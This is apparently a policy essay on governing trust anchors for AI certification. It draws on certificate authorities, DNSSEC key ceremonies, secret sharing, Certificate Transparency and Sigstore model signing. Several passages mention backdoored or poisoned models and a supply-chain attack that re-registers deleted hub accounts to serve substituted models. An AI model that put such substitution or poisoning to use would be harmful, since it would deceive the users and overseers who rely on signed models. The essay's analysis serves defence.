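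Large authorities have to reorganize as well. DigiCert moved its customers to newer roots in November 2026 to prepare for Google's limit of two roots per owner. DigiCert also recommends that customers with non-browser devices stop using browser-approved certificates where they can. Those customers relied on the same list as browsers for years, but Google designs its rules for Chrome users.

Browser makers consult others on some changes. Shorter certificate lifetimes went through the Forum, where authorities and browser makers had to approve them separately, as Sectigo explained. Google first wanted to limit roots to 7 years but moved to 15 after hearing from authorities, according to *Moving Forward, Together*, its page of proposals for future rules. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same limit for roots used for website certificates.

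But Google can also act quickly and alone. On December 3, 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting any authority's key of a common type called P-256. The change is part of Google's preparation for quantum computers, which could forge today's signatures. It takes effect on March 15, 2027, which gives websites 102 days. Older certificates are not exempt, so Chrome users will see a full-page warning when they visit an affected site that has done nothing. If the danger is as urgent as Google believes, this is the best argument for letting a browser maker act without a vote. Otherwise, many site owners will have rushed to comply because of one company's judgment.

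### Who could keep such a list for AI

A browser can refuse a certificate authority effectively because it checks every connection and websites can easily switch to another authority. In AI, the candidates for this role are cloud platforms, large buyers and insurers, and each lacks something that browser makers have.

Cloud platforms come closest to the position of browser makers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to many developers' models. Any of them could refuse to offer models without a report from an auditor it had approved, and the refusal would reach all its customers at once. But a cloud platform earns money each time a customer uses a model, while a browser maker earns nothing when a website uses a certificate. Google also makes its own models, Google and Amazon have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. If a platform dropped a competitor's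 model because the model's auditor was incompetent, the decision would still look self-interested. Developers can also get around a refusal by selling directly to customers or publishing weights that anyone can run.

Large buyers, such as governments, banks and hospital groups, have fewer conflicts of interest. They suffer directly if a model leaks patient records or approves bad loans, and they can name acceptable auditors in a contract. The US government already does something similar through FedRAMP, a program that recognizes the firms that assess cloud services.

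A single buyer lacks a browser maker's reach. A website that fails in Chrome loses most of its visitors, but a developer that loses one bank still has its other customers. The bank may have only three or four comparable models to choose from, so refusing one is a bigger loss for it than dropping an authority usually is for a browser maker. The bank also has no reason to consider harm to outsiders. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer.

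Buyers could gain influence by sharing a list of trust anchors, much as many Linux systems copy Mozilla's. Buyers that compete with each other would have to be careful about antitrust law. The CA/Browser Forum opens its face-to-face meetings with a warning not to discuss prices or divide up customers, and a buyers' group would need similar rules.

Insurers would pay for some of that harm to outsiders, up to the policy limit. But unlike browsers, they aren't in the middle of every transaction. An insurer usually reconsiders a policy once a year, and a developer that loses coverage can keep running its model unless a law or contract requires insurance. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to learn from when working out whose audits predict safety. Given that uncertainty, they can refuse to cover AI at all, which is cheaper than judging auditors. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording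 for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

These weaknesses differ enough that the candidates could make up for one another's. Buyers and insurers could jointly decide which auditors to accept, and cloud platforms could apply the list automatically. The platforms would then have less room to favor their own models, and the buyers would gain the reach they lack. The list would still not cover developers that sell only directly, unless enough customers required it in their contracts.

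## The case for splitting one key among several holders

Competing buyers might agree on a list of acceptable auditors but not want any one of them to hold the key that signs it. They could split the key into shares so that, say, five of seven holders must cooperate to sign. A thief or court that obtained one or two shares could not use them to sign anything.

### How a line hides a number

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person splitting the secret draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope. If the slope is 3, the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each holder gets the line's height at a different point, which is 10 at *x* = 1, 13 at *x* = 2 and 16 at *x* = 3.

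Two points determine a line, so any two holders can draw it and read off the secret, 7. The first holder alone knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but lines through that point can cross the vertical axis at any height. The secret could be 2, for example, if the slope were 8.

To require three holders, use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. To require *k* of them, use

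*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

where *s* is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. With that change, *k* − 1 shares fit every possible secret equally well, so no amount of computing power helps a thief who is one share short.

Pooling the shares is dangerous because the computer that combines them then has the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder use their own share to compute part of the signature. In the example, the first and third holders can recover the secret as 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16 = 7. Some signature schemes multiply the key by a number that depends on the message. If that number is 4, the first holder computes 4 × 1.5 × 10 = 60 and the third computes 4 × (−0.5) × 16 = −32. The total is 28, or 4 × 7, and neither holder has handed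 over a share. In a real scheme, the holders also mix in fresh random numbers so that no one can work backward to the shares or the key. FROST, a specification from 2024, describes how to do this for one common family of signatures.

A signature made with a split key looks like any other signature, so a relying party's software doesn't have to change. It also doesn't reveal which holders signed. A simpler option is to give each holder a separate key and count the signatures. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, does this for its root.

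### A ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-known shared trust anchor protects the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a network address. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory's answers. The chain of signatures ends at a single key for the root zone, the list of servers for .com, .org and every other top-level domain. ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, runs this key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which performs the functions known as IANA. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, store the public half of the key as their trust anchor.

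The root key signs only other keys. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, signs the zone with a working key, which the root key must sign. IANA therefore holds a signing ceremony about four times a year.

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
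2. Outside volunteers called crypto officers travel to one of two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has its own seven officers.
3. The officers help open the safe deposit boxes that contain their smart cards.
4. At least three of the seven insert their cards, one at a time, into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that contains the root key.
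5. IANA confirms that the keys in the file really came from Verisign, and the device signs them. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so the ceremony produces a series of them to cover the quarter.

The public can watch the ceremonies live or recorded, and a few people can attend in person. IANA's page for the November 2025 event, *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, advises observers to read the draft script first. Kolkman (2017), one of the Culpeper officers, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful" in *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony*.

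IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign from serving as an officer. It also sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so a thief who obtained the cards would need no other secret to use them.

For everyday signing, each site has complete copies of this key, and the device enforces the three-of-seven rule. Someone who could break into the device would get the whole key. IANA uses secret sharing only for recovery. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five can rebuild it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

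IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the volunteers by country, with only one of the fourteen crypto officers under the United States. The recovery holders include two Americans and one person each from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. But both sites are in the United States and have the same operator. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government option from 2008, would have gone further by giving fragments of the key to several organizations.

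### When the holders could not come

The arrangement nearly failed in 2020. In February a lock jammed the day before a ceremony, and workers spent about 20 hours drilling the safe open, according to *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* by Davies, who runs PTI. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from traveling to the April ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* acknowledged that spreading the roles around the world, which reduces risk in normal times, was now causing the difficulty.

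Without a ceremony, the signatures would have run out in July, according to Domain Incite, and resolvers that check them might have stopped finding signed sites. One of IANA's options was to drill open the officers' deposit boxes and use their cards without them. Myasoedov, replying on a public mailing list, warned that using the credentials in the officers' absence "will shatter confidence" in the model. Instead, four officers handed over their credentials, IANA staff stood in for them while they watched remotely, and the device signed nine months of keys rather than three.

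IANA kept the directory working openly, but while the pandemic kept the officers away, the operator's own employees supplied the quorum that is meant to check the operator. The option of drilling open the boxes also showed that the three-of-seven rule depends partly on IANA's restraint, because IANA controls the building that holds the boxes, the cards and the device. Outside audits give some reassurance about how it uses that control. IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit that found no exceptions.

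### Changing the key in October 2026

ICANN first replaced the root key in October 2018 and planned to do so every three years, but the second replacement took eight years. Slides on nog.fi, a site for Finnish network operators, list two delays. The pandemic ruled out normal face-to-face ceremonies until 2022, and IANA then abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the key's hardware was reaching the end of its life.

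IANA generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. The old key signed the list of keys that included the new one, and a resolver that saw the new key there for 30 days would automatically add it to its trust anchors. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had added the new key.

The new key replaced the old one on October 11, 2026, at 14:00 UTC, and ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* records no sign of widespread disruption. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found two complaints in user forums. One administrator said mail delivery had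 stopped on servers with older versions of Ubuntu, and the owner of an ASUS router said its firmware included only the old key.

ICANN will revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the old key's deletion for April 29 and the generation of another key for the next day.

That is a good result for a change that reached resolvers worldwide, but it took two and a half years from generating the key to using it, whereas Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys in 100 minutes. Splitting a key makes theft less likely but doesn't make the key easier to replace after a theft. Davies suggests publishing a standby key in advance, which would shorten an emergency change, but someone would have to guard that key equally well in a different place.

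### What the split is worth

Take a 5-of-7 key and suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. By the formula for k-of-n arrangements, the chance that at least five are compromised is

21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. The price is a risk of deadlock. If each holder also has a 5% chance of missing a given ceremony, three or more will be missing about 0.4% of the time, and the others cannot sign. With four ceremonies a year, that comes to about 1.5% a year.

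A 3-of-7 rule reverses the two figures, giving a 0.4% risk of compromise and a 6-in-a-million risk of a failed quorum. IANA's choices follow this logic. It requires three officers for routine signing, where delay is the main danger and a thief would also have to get into the site. Recovery requires five shares, which their holders keep off-site.

Under the any-of-n model, by contrast, any one of fifty issuers can act alone. Even if each is much safer than the seven holders, with a 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. On these numbers, the fifty-issuer system is thousands of times more likely to be compromised than one in which the seven holders must act together.

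The advantage of splitting a key among seven holders, five of whom must sign, depends on the holders failing independently. If there is also a 1% chance each year that one government coerces all seven, the total risk rises from 6 in a million to slightly over 1%, and coercion accounts for more than 99.9% of it. Requiring all seven to sign would hardly change the total, since a government that can force five holders to sign can force the other two. Moving holders out of that government's reach would reduce the risk much more.

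| Holders the government can coerce | Yearly chance that five of seven are compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 0.015% |
| 4 | 0.14% |
| 5 or more | 1.0% |

The table uses the same 1% chance of coercion and 5% chance for each remaining holder. It leaves out other governments, which might coerce holders of their own but would have to work together to coerce five.

Splitting a key gives less protection if one authority can give orders to five of the holders at once. Seven officials of one American agency, all answerable to the same president, are closer to one holder than to seven. Seven companies that depend on the same cloud platform have a similar problem. IANA's volunteers are well dispersed, but a US court order to ICANN could reach both vaults without involving the volunteers. Dividing the shares among rival states would reduce that risk.

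### Five separate anchors and a registry in crisis

Internet routing instead relies on several holders with separate keys. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides certificates for blocks of addresses, and the holder of a block uses its certificate to sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. Five regional registries hand out the addresses, and each holds its own trust anchor. Each anchor covers every address in the world, which keeps certificates valid when addresses move between regions. This means any of the five registries could technically certify addresses that belong to another region.

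AFRINIC, the registry for Africa and a company in Mauritius, put this arrangement under severe strain. It tried to take back about six million addresses from a member, Cloud Innovation, which sued. In July 2021 a Mauritian court temporarily froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. In 2022 AFRINIC lost its chief executive and was left with too few directors to make decisions. The court put a receiver in charge in September 2023. An election in June 2025 collapsed in a dispute over proxy votes, and members elected a new board that September.

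AFRINIC could technically certify any address on the internet, yet it had no working board for about three years and was under a court-appointed receiver for two of them. Its members lost their say over budgets, policy and leadership. But its staff kept the service running, members kept their certificates, the other four registries carried on as usual, and no evidence has emerged that anyone misused the key.

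The AFRINIC case counts against splitting in one respect. AFRINIC's key kept working because signing did not require a quorum of the board. If it had, African certificates would have started to lapse in 2022. Splitting a key allows disputes among its holders to disrupt daily operations, and the holders of an AI trust anchor would probably have more to disagree about than the volunteers at Culpeper.

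The crisis was also a fairly mild test, since nobody with control of the company tried to abuse the key. Lapses also do less damage in routing than in DNSSEC, because networks generally still carry traffic for addresses without a valid certificate, whereas a resolver that checks DNSSEC rejects an answer whose signature has expired. A designer choosing a threshold for AI certificates would first have to decide whether software should still run a model whose certificate has lapsed. If a hospital's software won't run an uncertified model, a failed quorum could shut down the hospital's system. The threshold could be higher if the software only showed a warning, since a failed quorum would then do less harm.

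### Signing and deciding

Splitting a key protects signing, but it doesn't help anyone decide what should be signed. IANA's volunteers have no say over what the root zone contains. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) explains that PTI checks change requests from top-level domain operators and that Verisign, the root zone's maintainer, carries them out. If PTI approved a fraudulent request to redirect .fr, Verisign would sign the result with its working key, even if the volunteers had followed every step of their script correctly.

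The gap would be wider for AI. People in a room can confirm in minutes whether a key belongs to Verisign, but there is no definite answer to whether an auditor is competent or a model is safe enough to release. Seven honest holders could sign a statement that a model had passed a worthless test.

*OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a network for registering AI agents and tools. The network has one root service, and a committee or a threshold vote above it can decide which registrars may operate. Xu, who works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, concedes that cryptography cannot distinguish a captured governance process from a legitimate one, because the signatures look the same.

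Supporters of splitting can reply that votes and appeals can also be divided. In Xu's design, a registrar needs both active approval from the governance layer and a valid credential from the root, so neither can admit a registrar on its own. The CA/Browser Forum requires separate majorities of certificate issuers and browser makers. An independent panel hears challenges to ICANN's decisions about domains. DotConnectAfrica, which had applied to run .africa, won such a case in 2015, and ICANN had to resume work on its application, although a competitor eventually got the domain.

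Dividing a decision among several people can prevent some mistakes but make others more likely. Suppose seven reviewers vote on each auditor that applies for a license, and each reviewer independently judges an applicant correctly 70% of the time. A single reviewer would admit 30% of the bad auditors. If five of the seven must approve, only about 3% of the bad auditors get in, but the panel also rejects 35% of the good ones. If every rejected applicant can appeal to a second panel of seven under the same rule, wrongful rejections fall to about 12%, while the share of bad auditors admitted rises to about 6%. If mistaken approvals are more dangerous than mistaken rejections, the accreditor could also let two or three reviewers suspend a license until the full panel votes, since a hasty suspension is easier to reverse than a catastrophe caused by a bad auditor.

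These figures, like those for the split key, assume independence, which is harder for reviewers to achieve. People in seven countries who all read the same report, based on tests that the developer arranged, can all make the same mistake. Placing them beyond the reach of one government would not help. Some of them would need their own access to the model and the freedom to choose their own tests.

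## The case for public logs of certificates and models

A transparency log might expose mistakes that splitting the key will not. For example, seven reviewers may approve a bad auditor because they all read the same misleading report. The log is a public record that its operator can add to but cannot secretly change or shorten. If browsers or buyers refuse every certificate that is missing from the log, a dishonest certifier can get a false certificate accepted only by leaving a signed copy of it in public. The method works with any root holder, so chip makers, governments and auditors could all keep their keys, and outsiders would see what they had signed.

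### How Certificate Transparency works

Website certificates already have such a system, called Certificate Transparency (CT). It dates from 2013 and was a response to failures such as the DigiNotar break-in, according to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) describes roughly the following process.

1. A certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
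2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two log operators on the browser's list. A certificate that lasts more than 180 days needs a third timestamp.
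5. Monitors download the new entries and warn domain owners about certificates they did not request.

A log's promise to add an entry is weaker than proof that the entry is already there, but proof takes longer. As the security blog Educated Guesswork explains, a log has to collect a batch of certificates before it can prove that any one of them is included. With one batch a day, a website would wait about 12 hours on average for its certificate.

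### Eight certificates in a tree

The operator of an ordinary database could edit it secretly. CT logs prevent this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash.

Suppose a log contains eight certificates, A to H. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. Hashing those in pairs gives ABCD and EFGH, and hashing these two together gives a single top hash. The operator signs the top hash along with the number of entries. Since a change to any certificate would change the top hash, this signature commits the operator to all eight.

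To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The checker hashes C, combines the result with D to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH to get the top hash. If it matches the signed top hash, C is in the log.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with *n* entries needs at most

log₂ *n*, rounded up

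A proof for a log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 960 bytes, which is shorter than many emails. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* showed about 1.54 billion certificates in one log in July 2026, and a proof for a log of that size takes 31 hashes.

A second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the signed top hash when the log had six certificates. That hash combined ABCD with EF. The log now has eight certificates, and its operator sends the monitor the hashes ABCD, EF and GH. The monitor combines the first two to recreate the old top hash, then uses all three to recreate the new one. If both match, the first six certificates are still in the log and unchanged. An operator that had replaced B could not find hashes that reproduced both top hashes.

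### What the logs have caught

In the best-known case, public logs revealed that Symantec had undercounted the certificates it issued without authorization. In September 2015, Google found an unauthorized certificate in the logs that Symantec had issued for Google's domains. Symantec reviewed its records and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google's engineers then searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains.

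Logs might also have exposed DigiNotar's false Google certificate sooner. Under today's rules, browsers would have rejected it unless it had timestamps from public logs, in which case Google could have seen it in those logs within about a day.

### What happens if a log lies

A log's operator can issue a timestamp for a certificate and then never publish the certificate in the log. No major browser checks the log for itself, partly because asking about a certificate would tell the operator which site the user was visiting.

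In the September 2026 analysis, Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exist in a given model. Treitz's model allowed certificate authorities, logs and monitors to be dishonest. CT passed the test if, after a browser accepted a false certificate, the evidence identified everyone responsible and no one else. The results below assume an honest monitor that knows which certificates the domain owner requested.

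| Arrangement | Identifies the authority behind a false certificate | Identifies a log that hides entries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | Only if the logs are honest | No |
| CT with auditing of timestamps | Yes, for audited certificates | Yes, for audited certificates |
| CT with users sharing log snapshots | Only if the logs are honest | Yes |

Chrome audits the logs by having users who opt in send a random sample of the certificates they encounter to a monitor at Google, which checks whether the logs published them. Nobody deployed snapshot sharing, which can expose a dishonest log. It cannot show which authority issued the missing certificate, because a snapshot does not contain the authority's signature.

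If Chrome audits each use of a certificate with probability *p*, an attacker who uses a hidden certificate *n* times is caught with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each target independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting an attack. With 300,000 targets, the scale of the DigiNotar attack, detection is almost certain. With 1,000 targets, the chance is about 10%. Auditing therefore works much better against mass surveillance than against an attack on one journalist.

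Even plain CT makes a secret forgery much harder. In the earlier example of thirty authorities, there was a 26% chance each year that somebody could issue a false certificate. To hide it, the bad authority also needs help from two of the seven log operators that Chrome accepts. If each operator also has a 1% chance of going bad each year, the chance that at least two do so in the same year is only 0.2%. The annual chance of a hidden forgery then falls to about 0.05%, assuming that authorities and logs fail independently. The real figure may be higher, because Google, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt run both.

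### Witnesses against split histories

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log. Suppose that after the first six certificates, it adds a false seventh to the version it shows one victim and a harmless seventh to the version it shows everyone else. Both versions correctly extend the same six entries, so the victim and the monitors each see valid proofs.

Witnesses prevent this by signing the log's snapshots. Each witness keeps the last snapshot it signed and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the log has only been added to since then. A witness that has signed the version with the harmless seventh certificate will not sign the other version.

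Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, added witnesses to a directory of encryption keys. The directory's software accepts a snapshot only if at least two of three named witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting snapshots would need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. In general, any two groups of *k* witnesses out of *n* share at least

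2*k* − *n*

members. With 3 of 10, the formula gives less than zero, so two groups might have nobody in common and the log could show each a different history. Valsorda notes that monitors would then have to see signatures from at least eight of the ten.

Witnesses need little storage because each keeps only the latest snapshot of a log. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians around the world host 15 small devices that act as witnesses. A single Google team, TrustFabric, operates them all, so by the reasoning about split keys they provide less protection than 15 independently operated witnesses would. Transparency.dev acknowledges that the network needs more independent operators. Witnesses also do not inspect the entries, so they will sign a snapshot containing false certificates if entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed.

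### What a signed model proves

AI models, like websites, can be replaced with fakes. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2025 position paper, warned that attackers could replace a model with malware, and that some had already exploited weaknesses of this kind. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The recommended method uses Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and the project's technical pages describe the steps.

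1. The developer's software logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and receives a signed token that names the account or the automated workflow.
2. The software creates a new pair of keys in memory. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token, publishes a certificate that links the key to the account, and sends it back. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
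4. The software hashes the model's files, signs the hashes and discards the private key.
5. It submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns a signed record of the time.
6. A user's software later hashes the files again and checks the signature. It uses the recorded time to confirm that the certificate was valid when the developer signed, and compares the signer with the one the user expected.

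A Sigstore signing key exists for only a few minutes, so a developer has no long-term key to lose, and Sigstore rarely needs to revoke a certificate.

A valid signature proves that the files came from a particular account and have not changed since they were signed. As Sigstore's *Threat Model* points out, it does not prove that the right person was using the account or that the files are any good. A thief who takes over a developer's account can sign a backdoored model, and the signature will pass every check. An impostor's signature from an account with a similar name will also pass, unless the user knows which account to expect.

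A signature also doesn't show whether the training data was poisoned. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants developers to sign both a model and records of how they made it (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025). Such records would make it harder for developers to change their account later, but the records would still be the developers' own statements.

A signature covers only files, and a hospital that uses a model over the internet never receives them. It would need attestation from the cloud company's hardware to learn whether the model running there has the same hash as the one in the log.

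### Three of five root keys

Sigstore's software trusts Fulcio and Rekor because their keys are on a list signed by the project's root holders. In June 2021, five root holders created their own keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. Sigstore chose them for their expertise and to represent a range of employers and regions, according to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021). At least three root holders must sign any change to the list.

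An older copy of Sigstore's *root-signing* records lists the holders as Joshua Lock, Bob Callaway, Dan Lorenc, Marina Moore and Santiago Torres-Arias. Callaway works at Google, Lorenc runs the security company Chainguard, and Torres-Arias teaches at Purdue University. Four of the five had served since 2021.

The damage from a break-in depends on which part of the system an attacker controls.

| Attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
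|---|---|---|
| A developer's account | Sign any model as that developer | The developer may notice the entry in the log |
| An identity provider | Sign as any of its account holders | Account holders may notice entries in the log |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in anyone's name | The log shows them; root holders can replace Fulcio's key |
| Rekor | Give false signing times or deny that a signature exists | Monitors may notice; root holders can replace Rekor's key |
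| Three root keys | Replace Fulcio, Rekor and the other services | Monitors may notice, but the project cannot recover without its root keys |

The root is much better protected than the identity providers. As in the earlier 3-of-5 example, if each holder has a 1% yearly risk of compromise, the root's risk is about 1 in 100,000. But a developer who signs with a Google account depends on Google alone. If Google also has a 1% yearly risk, the threshold at the root does not reduce it. A buyer that wanted more protection could require two signatures made through different identity providers.

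### Who controls the model hubs

Most people get open models from a hub. The largest, Hugging Face, is a private company whose investors include Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. The main alternatives are Google's Kaggle, Alibaba's ModelScope and NVIDIA's NGC catalog.

On Hugging Face, the owner of an account can replace a model's files, erase the history of earlier versions or delete the model. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that many other programs downloaded automatically. Hugging Face can also block downloads on its own initiative, as it did in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board. An intruder, such as the one that got into Hugging Face in 2026, might also try to change files.

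Deleted accounts create another risk. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and upload a different model under the old address. Programs that requested the model by name would then download the attacker's version.

Signing and logging would help in all these cases. If the owner deleted a model, the log would still record its hash and signer, so anyone with a copy could check that it was genuine. If somebody else took over the name, their files would fail the check against the original signer. China's state register of AI services cannot support these checks, because its public list has no hashes.

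NVIDIA has signed models in its catalog since July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. Sigstore suggests that hubs could verify signatures when developers upload models and show the result on each model's page. That would be useful, but much weaker than the rule for websites, where certificate authorities log certificates because browsers refuse those without timestamps. Model signing would be as effective only if hubs, or the software that loads models, rejected unsigned files.

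### Secrets in a public log

A public log can contain hashes instead of the documents themselves, which helps protect the unreleased models and confidential audits that developers may worry about revealing. A hash of model weights reveals nothing about them, because nobody can guess billions of numbers and check whether they match. Short or predictable entries need more care. Valsorda found that hashing email addresses was not enough, since an attacker could hash a long list of likely addresses and look for matches. The directory therefore uses a hash that only its operator can compute but anyone can check.

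AI audits could use the same method. Suppose every auditor had to log a hash of its contract when an audit began and a hash of its report when the audit ended. A developer that dropped a strict auditor halfway would leave an entry with no matching report. An accreditor could then ask to see the contract, and the developer could not deny that the audit had started. This would make it much harder for a developer to try one auditor after another in secret.

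### Logs that nobody reads

A log exposes a false certificate only if somebody checks the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that an entry is not trustworthy just because it is in the log, and Fulcio does not check its own log for certificates issued to the wrong people. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* adds that people often do some of the checks and assume they have done them all. Only one of the four checks it lists tests whether the entries are correct, while the others test whether the log's operator is honest.

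Even specialists can miss unauthorized certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the small Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to Cloudflare. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to new certificates, but it learned about these only in September 2025, after outsiders had noticed them in the logs. It admitted that its alerts had not covered certificates for internet addresses.

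Logs are hard to monitor partly because of their size. The Sectigo log with 1.54 billion certificates was growing by about 430,000 an hour, and a monitor has to download every certificate to find the few that matter to one company. Valsorda and others are developing a searchable index that a log's operator could not falsify, which they expected to be ready for general use before the end of 2026.

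Supporters of logs can answer that one honest watcher is enough, and that anyone can be that watcher. Fina's certificates did come to light, and Fina could not deny them because the entries were signed. Watching is also getting easier, as Trail of Bits has helped prepare a free tool that checks Sigstore's log and warns developers when somebody uses their identity. A log of AI audits would be much smaller, with perhaps a few hundred entries a year, so one journalist could read them all. But false entries would be harder to spot, because no one could recognize a false claim that a model is safe as readily as Cloudflare can recognize a certificate it never requested.

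### A few firms run most of the logs

The other objection is that logs move trust from one small group of companies to another. Apart from Let's Encrypt, the larger certificate authorities mostly use logs owned by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a post from spring 2026.

With so few operators, an administrative delay can cause trouble. Apple requires timestamps from two operators, but Stradling (2025) pointed out in *Call for 2027 Log Shards* that in November 2025 only one company, Sectigo, had logs on Apple's list that were ready for certificates expiring in 2027. Certificates could last 398 days at the time, so authorities would start issuing ones that expired in 2027 before the end of the month. Older logs at Let's Encrypt and the Chinese company TrustAsia covered the first weeks of January 2027, which allowed a little more time.

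Defenders of the system can reply that a log operator has much less power than a certificate authority because it cannot forge a certificate. It can hide or refuse an entry, but an authority it refuses can go to another log. Small operators can also enter the market. In March 2026, Let's Encrypt began to favor a newer type of log and moved much of its traffic to two small organizations, Geomys and IPng Networks.

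But entry to the list depends on Google. Treitz concludes that Google in effect decides which logs count, even for other browsers, because few websites would use a certificate that Chrome rejected. Google also runs logs on the list, a large certificate authority, and the only monitor that audits Chrome's timestamps. If Google's authority and log were both corrupted, hiding a forgery would still require a second log operator, but Google would be auditing the timestamps while itself under suspicion.

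The designers of a log for AI certificates could avoid this from the start by requiring signatures from witnesses that neither certify models nor run the log. Competing developers would make good witnesses, since each has a reason to expose favoritism toward the others. They would not have to trust each other or share a key, and a witness that refused to sign could not block the log if enough others signed.

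## The case for rival states holding the anchor jointly

Competing developers can watch over one log because they answer to the same courts and buy chips from the same suppliers. Rival governments have no such common ground. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without testing it first. Neither would accept an attestation that ends in the root key of a chipmaker from the other country, such as NVIDIA in the United States or Huawei in China. Giving the key to a neutral body would not solve this, because both sides would still have to trust whoever built that body's computers. The remaining option is equipment that both sides have checked, with keys that neither can use alone.

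The United States and China are a long way from needing a jointly held anchor. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). About a week later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). In November he and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Shih, Song and colleagues (2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*) argue that verification could let the two countries agree on more, because each would have better grounds to believe the other was keeping its word.

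### Why inspectors cannot check a finished chip

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. To see them all, an inspector would have to image the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and repeat, which destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues add that nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical, so a clean result for one chip does not show that another is clean. Inspectors could watch the chips being made instead, but they would see trade secrets that companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and their governments, guard closely.

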